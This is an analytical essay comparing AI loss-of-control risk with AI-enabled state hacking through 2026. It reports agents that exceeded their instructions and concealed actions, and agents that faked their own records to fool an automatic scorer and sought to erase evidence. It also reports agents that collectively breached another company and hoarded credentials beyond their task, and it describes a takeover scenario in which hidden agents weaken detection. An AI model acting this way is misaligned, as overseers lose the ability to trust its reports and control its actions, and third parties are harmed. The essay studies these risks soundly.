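The agents' behaviour had precedents. In May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in February and March, but could not have made them hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

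For the same project, METR collected 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, and it gives their sources in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*.

| Where METR found the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
| METR's own tests | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

The collection shows that such behaviour is real and varied, and METR believes most of the publicly reported cases happened during ordinary use. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent exceeded its instructions and concealed something. In five, it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. None of the agents managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so routine checks could have caught them all.

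The count doesn't measure how common such behaviour is, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without incident. It also can't be used to identify the company with the worst models. Almost half the cases came from Anthropic's reports, probably in part because Anthropic publishes more detail. METR also picked the most interesting examples from more than 100 cases of cheating in its own tests, and it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. The companies could leave the project without any announcement, and METR admits that its need for good relations with them influenced some of its judgements.

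The July breach went further than anything in the collection. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked parts of their own records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. The fakes were small and aimed at the automatic scorer, and OpenAI says they did not affect the logs its monitors use. But in May METR had reassured readers partly by saying that no agent had effectively erased evidence, and by July agents were working hard to find ways to erase it.

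### Warning of a takeover, or badly run test

Cotra thinks the breach was a warning of a full AI takeover. Writing in a personal capacity that August, Cotra judged that it was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to such a takeover. In the scenario Cotra fears, AI agents start a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company and weaken the systems meant to detect it. More capable models join them. The company hands over more and more of its work to AI, including the development of new models, until the hidden group effectively runs the company. By then, governments and armies may depend on the same AI systems.

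Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, or by around the end of February 2027. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls relying on better test security alone a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will get better at finding gaps.

Sceptics blame people. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued that systems built for ExploitGym are meant to break into servers, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, said in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that switching off safeguards "is a human decision". Lawfare, however, found OpenAI's account revealing because it described neither negligence nor a badly configured test. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, called the breach disconcerting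 but saw it as a kind of upper bound on how bad things could be, since the usual protections were off.

OpenAI's later findings support the sceptics. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some conditions. OpenAI's current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but nobody had applied such monitoring to these tests. The test itself was also partly to blame. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI calls the episode an outlier.

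Other findings support Cotra. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack a test program, not to form a group or attack another company. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unauthorised, but joined anyway. Some refused, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing soon took part. The behaviour began before ExploitGym. OpenAI found that unauthorised messages and attempts to probe forbidden systems had become more common during an earlier training run, which had sometimes rewarded them. Newport wrote in July, before OpenAI and the outside investigators had published these findings.

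Poor test security explains why the agents succeeded but not why they tried, which the way OpenAI trained them helps to explain. Human carelessness is also one way loss of control could happen, so OpenAI's sloppiness is not a reason to dismiss the danger. And a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once, because a single agent started the message board that about 1,200 agents used.

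The breach is weaker evidence for Bengio's fear of machines that try to preserve themselves. The agents were pursuing a good score, and some let their own runs fail in order to help the others. OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. But some stopped working on their tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group later. People who fear an AI takeover expect this behavior to matter most, because access helps with almost any goal.

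### Whether the danger is too vague to rank

Some researchers object that extinction scenarios are too imprecise to compare with threats that already have victims. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) that media attention to extinction risk was "disproportionate to its likelihood of happening". Sceptics told the broadcaster that warnings about an AI attack on the whole of society are usually vague and hypothetical. Even Peter Slattery, an MIT researcher who takes the danger seriously, said it was very uncertain whether AI could improve itself in a rapid loop.

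One reply is that uncertainty is a reason for caution. The presentation to the California State Assembly described loss of control as having "extreme severity" and "unknown likelihood", and concluded that policymakers should apply the precautionary principle, which means acting before the evidence is complete. It also noted that early action could prove ineffective or unnecessary. This is a reasonable argument for preparing for loss of control, but not for ranking it first, because the same argument applies to mirror life, which also has extreme severity and an unknown likelihood.

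A better reply is that the early steps toward loss of control are no longer vague, even if the final outcome is. Researchers can test whether agents can start a rogue deployment, how long it would survive, and whether they try to hide it. Cotra's forecast for February 2027 is specific enough to be proved wrong. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology told ABC News that vague instructions might next time lead a swarm of agents "to attack hospitals instead of Hugging Face". That would be a disaster well short of extinction, and people could compare it directly with a state attack on a hospital.

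The later steps remain much less certain. Nobody has seen a rogue deployment survive a determined effort to remove it, or AI systems pass hidden aims from one generation to the next until they controlled a company. There is a strong case for paying attention to loss of control before 2029, but the case for ranking it first depends mostly on these unobserved steps.

### The same skill behind two threats

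The agents that caused harm in July did so by hacking. They found unknown vulnerabilities, stole credentials and moved through another company's network, as a state hacking unit would. Better hacking ability increases both the danger from hostile states and the danger from agents that nobody controls, which makes the two harder to rank separately. The breach shows what agents can do for a state, but it was not a state operation and should not also be counted as one.

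OpenAI warns in its technical report that attackers will refine such groups of agents and use them deliberately, in attacks more sophisticated than the one in July. States are already moving toward such attacks. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, cites reports that Anthropic placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations with AI, presumably against China and Iran.

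A government that ran large teams of attack agents would recreate many of the conditions of July on purpose. It would remove safeguards, because a model that refuses to attack is useless to it. It would want agents that persist with very hard targets, share what they learn and avoid detection. It would also give them internet access, which OpenAI's agents had to obtain for themselves. It might even run a stolen model that it did not fully understand. If the agents then spread beyond their targets and their operators could not stop them, the operation would involve both state misuse and loss of control.

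Such an accident might also be harder to recognise. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. A government in the same position could easily blame a rival for an attack the rival had not ordered. Secrecy would add to the difficulty, since an intelligence agency is unlikely to let METR read its agents' transcripts.

Some precautions work against both loss of control and state cyber attacks, including close monitoring and strict limits on what agents can reach. Alignment training, which teaches an agent to do exactly what its operators want, reduces the danger of losing control of it, but the resulting agent would also be useful to a hostile government.

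## The case that the cyber danger is manageable

Many security specialists think ordinary measures, such as close monitoring and strict limits on access, can also contain state hacking. They accept that states hack with AI, but argue that cyber attacks have so far done limited harm, that the best-protected systems are very hard to break into, and that most intruders get in through weaknesses their victims could have fixed years ago. They also distrust the warnings, because the loudest often come from companies that sell AI or security.

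### Two sceptics in autumn 2025

John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, made this case in *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, which the news site Transformer published in autumn 2025. His main reason was that past attacks have done limited damage. Even NotPetya, a 2017 attack that was perhaps the costliest ever, did $10 billion of damage, a small sum for the world economy. He also saw "a very high capability bar", because an attack involves many different tasks and a lot of independent action in unfamiliar surroundings. He thought AI that could get into the most secure systems would be "very close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work).

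Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, told the same site that he was "not worried". He said early results from telling AI systems to break into networks were "not zero, but they're not great". He expected AI to improve and called the interim "kind of scary", but thought defenders would gain more in the long run. Juraj Jánošík, head of AI at the security company ESET, thought AI was still far from acting without a person to give it a purpose.

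Carissa Véliz, who studies the ethics of AI at Oxford, disagreed. She said nobody had used language models in these ways before, so there were no past data for calculating the risk, and people "might feel safer than we are".

### How their views fared

| View in autumn 2025 | Events to December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI does poorly when told to break into a network (Schneier) | AI agents broke into Hugging Face and other real systems | Failed within a year |
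| AI needs a person to give it a purpose (Jánošík) | People set OpenAI's agents a test, but the agents themselves decided to attack another company | Partly failed |
| Getting into the most secure systems takes something close to AGI (Halstead) | No publicly known case | Still stands, though secret operations could contradict it |
| The record gives little reason to expect a catastrophe (Halstead) | No catastrophic attack | Still stands |

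The Hugging Face breach was not an isolated incident. Weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute described 19 cases in which agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during cyber tests. According to the security company ReversingLabs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them.

Schneier's tone had changed much earlier. On 2 October 2025, Schneier (2025) endorsed a prediction in *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance* that attackers would have the advantage for three to five years. Six days later, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) wrote in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that AI agents "are now hacking computers" and sometimes surpassed elite human hackers. So when he said "I'm not worried", he was probably never predicting a quiet few years. By July 2026, Schneier (2026) had answered his question from the year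 before, writing in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that models could break into networks, steal data and destroy systems with little detailed direction.

Halstead has revised his view of the timing. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied programs that spread by themselves and destroy or lock up data. They think the main obstacle is writing an "elite exploit", which is attack code that works on widely used software, needs no action from the victim and gives the attacker deep control. Before Claude Mythos Preview appeared, they asked about twenty cybersecurity experts and superforecasters when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write one within three months. The median answers fell between 2029 and 2032.

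Halstead and Righetti now say these dates "appear conservative". They don't think any publicly released model has reached that level, but they can't rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos and without safeguards would reach it.

### What the missing catastrophe proves

The sceptics' strongest remaining argument is that no catastrophe has happened. A machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Cybersecurity Tools Pose Imminent Global Risk, Prompting Regulatory and Insurance Shifts* (2026) said in July that no major AI-driven cyber incident had yet occurred.

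But attackers have had the new abilities for only months, and a short quiet period is weak evidence about a rare disaster, as it is with biological attacks. If the models of spring 2026 had raised the chance of a catastrophic attack to 10 per cent a year, the chance of no such attack from April to December would still be about 93 per cent, compared with about 99 per cent if the risk were 1 per cent a year. Most attackers have had even less time with the best models, because Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to about 150 vetted organisations.

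Luck and the attackers' choices also help explain the older record. WannaCry, the other major worm of 2017, contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours, and the makers of NotPetya designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions could have done about ten times as much damage as NotPetya.

Smaller harms could grow without anyone noticing. In GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, Kamile Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. An increase of a fifth from AI would add $100 billion a year, but the existing data are too poor to show such a rise directly. The lack of a visible jump in losses is therefore only weak evidence that AI has changed little.

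### Hard targets and noisy intruders

Matthew van der Merwe's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (GovAI, July 2026) adds detail to Halstead's point about difficulty. To do $100 billion of damage, attackers would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any known cyber attack on a grid has caused. Van der Merwe found no single technical problem that AI could solve to make this possible. The main obstacle is organising attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets that require different skills.

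This obstacle may not last, because AI agents can increasingly organise many tasks at once. About 1,200 agents organised themselves during OpenAI's test. Van der Merwe also thinks a $10 billion attack would be considerably easier, so the difficulty of attacking a whole grid protects people mainly against the worst case.

States can also choose easier targets. *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, a comment piece in the conservative US outlet Washington Free Beacon, describes how Iranian hackers shut down a minor British power plant for several days in July 2026. The intrusion was relatively unsophisticated and did little damage, so it supports the sceptics' view that the harm is limited but not their view that such attacks are difficult.

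AI-run attacks were also relatively easy to detect at the time of the March 2026 advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and set off noticeable alerts, according to LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a set of anonymous notes on that advice. The NCSC expected AI to multiply attacks on "soft" targets sooner than on "hard" ones. Being easy to detect matters most to the best intruders. Lawfare points out that patient, well-funded groups often have plenty of unknown flaws to use, and that deception is far more important to them.

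Later events have weakened this argument. The Russian group GTG-20006 used agents to evade detection, and OpenAI's agents looked for ways to erase evidence. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym test continue after receiving one. The NCSC itself has called for immediate action because AI is making it easier and faster for attackers to find and exploit weaknesses, according to NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*.

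### Neglected basics

In September 2026 Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, told a security conference that AI "hasn't created a new set of problems". CyberScoop's *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says* reports that he blamed decades of neglect of basic security measures, such as installing updates, protecting passwords and limiting access to important systems. Jason Bilnoski, a senior FBI official, agreed that the solutions were not new.

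The attacks behind Google's November warning fit this description. CyberCube's *AI demands new approach to cyber underwriting* (2026), from a company that analyses risk for insurers, points in particular to badly configured accounts and systems without the latest updates. If intruders mostly use old weaknesses, organisations can stop many of them without a breakthrough in defence.

However, organisations have had this advice for a long time. Schneier observes that the Five Eyes agencies' recommendations of June 2026 are the same ones experts discussed at a US Senate hearing in 1998. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the US policy institute IAPS, warns that many systems still go without available updates for months or years. Nick Andersen, the head of CISA, drew a much less comforting conclusion than "the solutions are not new", telling the same conference that without serious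 and rapid changes, the people in the room would have to explain to their families why they had not done enough.

Owners can't quickly fix some systems, such as cars, electrical transformers, and old banking and airline systems (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026, *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*). Updates also don't protect against flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, and AI could make such flaws much easier to find. Other basic security measures, such as dividing a network into separate parts, can still limit how far an intruder gets.

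### Controls on agents

The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 led to talk of doomsday, which several security specialists rejected. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who took the incidents seriously but called it "magical thinking" to conclude that AI will hack everything, control everything and kill everyone. Matt Tait, who used to work for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, saw "zero chance" that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves and run elsewhere, because they need what are in effect supercomputers. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, said companies could monitor their agents and restrict their permissions, with some loss of speed and capability.

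Ciaran Martin, who once led the NCSC, objected to Amodei's warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might create a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, capable of taking over the entire internet. Martin said this was "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the botnet would break in, survive or escape the police.

These are good replies to people who fear that agents will escape, but they do little to answer fears of state hacking. A government can have its own data centres, its police won't arrest its own hackers, and it has reasons to remove the controls that Hartman recommends. Even against accidents, those controls work only if companies use them, and OpenAI did not fully use them before the Hugging Face breach.

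### Who gains from the alarm

Schneier both shares and distrusts the alarm about Mythos. *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (Schneier, 2026) called the launch "very much a PR play". A month later, his *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* added that Anthropic didn't seem to have the resources to release such an expensive model to everyone, and that hinting at its capabilities was a good way to raise the company's valuation.

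Estimates of the damage from hacking raise similar doubts. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates of the cost of cybercrime, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. They note that commercial incentives may have inflated many of the headline figures from security companies.

One of the best arguments against Anthropic's publicity is that the security company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published findings of software flaws with older, cheaper models. That would make Mythos less special than Anthropic suggested, but it would also make the danger look greater, because more attackers would already have some of the same ability. Schneier points out that finding a flaw is still easier than turning it into an attack, but he thought the people who were panicking were "correct about the problem", even if nobody could predict the timing.

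Sceptics such as SentinelOne and ESET also have a commercial interest, because they sell security products and benefit if customers believe that established defences work. Victims provide better evidence. Hugging Face disclosed the July breach before it knew whose agents were responsible, so its account did not begin as an AI company's attempt to promote a powerful model.

### AI as a normal technology

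The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) offer a more general reason to expect that societies will cope. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world, rather than to a separate species. They distinguish a technology's invention from its development into useful tools and from its diffusion, the social process by which people adopt those tools. According to the legal review site Jotwell, they consider most recent advances in generative AI to be inventions, with widespread adoption still far off.

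*At a glance* is Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their most important essays up to August 2026. None is specifically about cyber security. In the most relevant, from May 2026, they ask whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention and urge people not to skip "the hard work of AI governance". In an older essay, they compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Applied to hacking, this view implies that most of the defence has to happen outside the model, through software repairs, monitoring and law enforcement.

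The history of worms gives the argument some support. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms, some of which infected tens of millions of computers. Companies then improved their security, and Halstead and Righetti note that states have carried out the major attacks of recent years.

But slow adoption is less reassuring in hacking than in most fields, because it slows defenders more than attackers. A hospital has to find money for a new security system, test it and train its staff. A hacking unit can try a new model the day it comes out and loses little if the model fails. Institutions are also less ready than the argument requires. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the US think tank CSIS, finds that the US government needs to handle even smaller attacks better, especially by improving coordination between agencies.

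The period of frequent worms lasted about seven years. Schneier and Raghavan expect defence to win "eventually, probably", but think a few years of constant hacks may come first. Those years could cover most of the time to the end of 2029. The cyber danger could therefore be manageable in the long run and still be the most pressing one until then.

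## How much AI adds to what states can already do

Even if attackers have the advantage for the next few years, AI helps a state only as far as it improves on what the state can already do. The leading cyber powers employ expert teams, and a model that only matches their expertise adds little. AI matters to a state if it makes possible operations that even the best teams could not carry out before, lets the same staff attack more targets, or brings weaker states closer to the leaders' abilities.

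The best evidence is for AI increasing how much hacking a state can do. In the GTG-1002 campaign, a Chinese group gave most of the hands-on work to Claude. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, cites the security company Palo Alto Networks, which said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks. That is at least 17 times the usual pace, but the company sells security products, and authorised testers, unlike attackers, don't have to hide.

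The evidence that AI lets states do things their best experts could not is weaker. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Claude Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but said the model had not found entirely new classes of flaw. A government that already employs such researchers would gain more of the same skill. This can still open new targets, because a team large enough to search everything may find a way into a system that a small team would have given up on. Finding the mathematical weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 is a better candidate for something experts could not do before.

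Open-weight models are the most obvious help for weaker states. In July 2026 one such model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took over a small simulated company network on its own in one of ten attempts. That ability would add little to an agency with hundreds of good hackers, but it might help one with almost none.

### From puzzles to whole networks

The simplest tests of hacking ability are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Cybench is a set of 40 such tasks from four professional competitions. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified to a US congressional subcommittee that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 40 (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). Cybench can therefore no longer show how much better the next model is.

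The UK's AI Security Institute sets harder challenges. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests a skill in isolation, while a real intrusion links dozens of steps.

To test that, the institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 computers in four sub-networks. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting to complete takeover, and the institute estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

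Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a test range built around industrial equipment, where it got stuck in the ordinary office computers. In a further round of testing, the AI Security Institute found that a later version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. Estimates of what AI can do may therefore go out of date even if no new product is released.

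Experts disagree about whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in AI progress. Meserole told Congress that its abilities were in line with long-term trends and should not have surprised anyone. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and estimated that the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different skills. Meserole pointed to software engineering and the discovery of flaws, while Epoch AI's index mostly measures exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at developing exploits, but its gain at finding flaws is harder to see. It found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it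 did better than earlier tools. Reports of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations rose to more than three times their 2025 level in May 2026, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in model use to the search, so the rise may partly reflect greater effort.

Better exploit development is probably more valuable to an intelligence service than better detection of flaws, because a flaw is useless for breaking in until someone can exploit it. Developing exploits also takes scarce experts a long time.

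### The hardest range so far

Progress since then has been fast. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a study of AI and national cyber defence (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), Britain's NCSC reported in March 2026 that no public model could complete a realistic simulated attack on a company, though the best one got more than halfway for about £65. By December, two models completed a much harder simulated attack every time.

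The AI Security Institute built the Zero Energy range with stronger security controls and without deliberately planting a way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

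The result has limits because the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC nonetheless urged organisations to reassess their resilience now.

The institute expects to test other developers' models later, so Zero Energy does not yet offer a comparison with the Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 families. Fable 5 is a limited version of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to vetted partners. On CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack scenarios from the security company Irregular, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7 per cent of runs, compared with 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 16.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. Google's older Gemini 3 Pro scored zero, but that is weak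 evidence of how Gemini 4 would perform.

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra goes further than the outside evidence. Its *Safety overview* (2026) classes the model as the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which a model, given suitable tools and access, could discover unknown flaws and work out attacks on many well-defended systems without a human directing each step. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also concludes that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

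Irregular also tested separate skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on network attacks, up from 94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85. It scored 52 per cent on evading detection, up from 51. That was the smallest improvement, and evasion is among the skills that careful state groups need most, because espionage and pre-positioning depend on staying hidden.

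### Why a defended network is harder

On most of these ranges, nobody tries to stop the attacker. The model starts with access to the network and can try again if it fails. The institute does not penalise it for actions that would set off an alarm.

Retries make a mediocre model look better. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 65 per cent. A defended network may allow only one or two mistakes. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and each failure leads the defenders to shut the attacker out with probability *d*. The chance of ever succeeding is then

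chance of success = *s* / (1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*))

If *d* is 50 per cent, a model that succeeds once in ten attempts has an 18 per cent chance of getting in, and one that succeeds six times in ten has a 75 per cent chance. If nobody is watching, *d* is zero and both get in eventually. The 50 per cent is invented, and real attempts on the same network are not independent, since an approach that failed once will often fail again. But the formula shows why the best models matter most against well-defended targets, while a cheaper, weaker model may be enough against neglected ones.

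Tests can also understate what a state could do. The institute limited each attempt on The Last Ones to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. A government could pay for more tokens and have experienced hackers step in when the model got stuck.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics and do not come from a programmer's mistake in one product.

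Both companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that the US standards agency, NIST, adopted because quantum computers might one day break the old ones. The companies had told the US government about the findings and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They brought forward their move to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

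Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the US government had identified the affected standards or disclosed whether the models had broken any of them completely or only weakened the assumptions behind them. The announcement does not support online speculation that widely used methods such as RSA had collapsed.

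Anthropic had already published other cryptographic results, which are easy to confuse with this one. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and to attack a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use. Later Anthropic papers described theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, but the US National Security Agency (NSA) has announced no plan to abandon ML-KEM, one of the two. The companies say the weaknesses they announced in December are unrelated to those papers.

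Breaking a cipher would add more to what a state can do than any result on a cyber range. The NSA warned in an advisory of 2 December that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (reproduced in part in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). A government that had stored years of messages could read them after breaking the cipher, without having to break into anything new, and the owners could not protect what it had already copied.

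No public evidence shows that a foreign government has found the same weaknesses. But two companies found weaknesses independently, which makes it less likely that the discovery depended on one brilliant researcher or one unusual model. The companies also pointed out that other countries have laboratories too.

### What Senator Warner said about classified systems

Another widely repeated claim is much weaker evidence than it sounds. On 11 June 2026 Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the US Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate banking hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of advanced models before release.

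The best available check on how much AI adds to states' abilities is the Associated Press report *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). An unnamed US official confirmed to the AP that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems. The official said the model had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

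After The Economist quoted Warner's remark, social media users claimed the test was a confirmed breach of the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that no such breach occurred. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said it would be a mistake to read the remark literally. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and he regretted not adding caveats.

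It is therefore reasonable to believe that Mythos quickly found flaws in some classified American systems. Nobody has confirmed on the record how many systems the test covered, whether the model got into any of them, what access it started with, or how much human testers helped. A foreign government attacking from outside would probably have less access than testers working with the owners' permission.

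### How foreign governments get capable models

Renting a model is the simplest route, and GTG-1002 took it. But the developer can watch what the customer does, ban the account and tell the victims. Developers also hold back some abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a plan to give GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first to a group of testers, and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

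Commercial access also makes distillation possible, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic accused Alibaba-affiliated operators of doing this. Meserole warns that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that state-linked hackers could use the resulting models against the United States.

Domestic AI developers give a state a large advantage, but few states have them. Woodward and Rogoyski note that only a few companies, all in the United States and China, make the most capable models. A Chinese agency could ask a Chinese company for a model without the usual restrictions, perhaps before its public release, and no American company would see how the agency used it. Russia, Iran and North Korea have to rely mostly on other countries' models.

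Open-weight models attract those three because nobody can cut off access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) worked with the UK institute to test Kimi K3 and published the results on 23 July. Moonshot later released the model's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

| Model | Access | Average steps completed on The Last Ones (of 32) | Complete takeovers in ten attempts |
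|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (April 2026) | Closed | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Open-weight | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Open-weight | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US models in July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but it was much weaker than the best closed models at exploiting flaws. It was tested on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. The assessment was preliminary, and its overall estimate of Kimi K3's ability is based on that one exploit test. The agencies also removed the American models' safeguards, so the gap between Kimi K3 and the versions that ordinary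 customers can rent is smaller than the gap in scores.

The size of the gap depends on the measure. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones about 100 days after Mythos Preview first did, which suggests a gap of little more than three months. It completed 17 steps on average, close to the average for Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier. Kimi K3 had not caught up at all on exploits.

Broader estimates give somewhat longer gaps. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at six to seven months. If that gap held, an open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, would appear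 around March or April 2027. The institute cautions that past gaps do not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability. Even if the gap were three times as long, such a model would appear well before the end of 2029.

Open-weight models are also cheap. A full-length attempt on a cyber range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.6. But the largest open models need powerful machines. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each. A government can easily afford such machines, and a criminal group could rent them.

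### Stealing a model

A state could skip the delay by stealing the weights (the trained parameters) of a closed model, perhaps one not yet released. The developer could then no longer monitor how the state used the model or ban it, and the state could train away the model's refusals. According to Mahmood, no major AI company could prevent such a theft by a sophisticated state.

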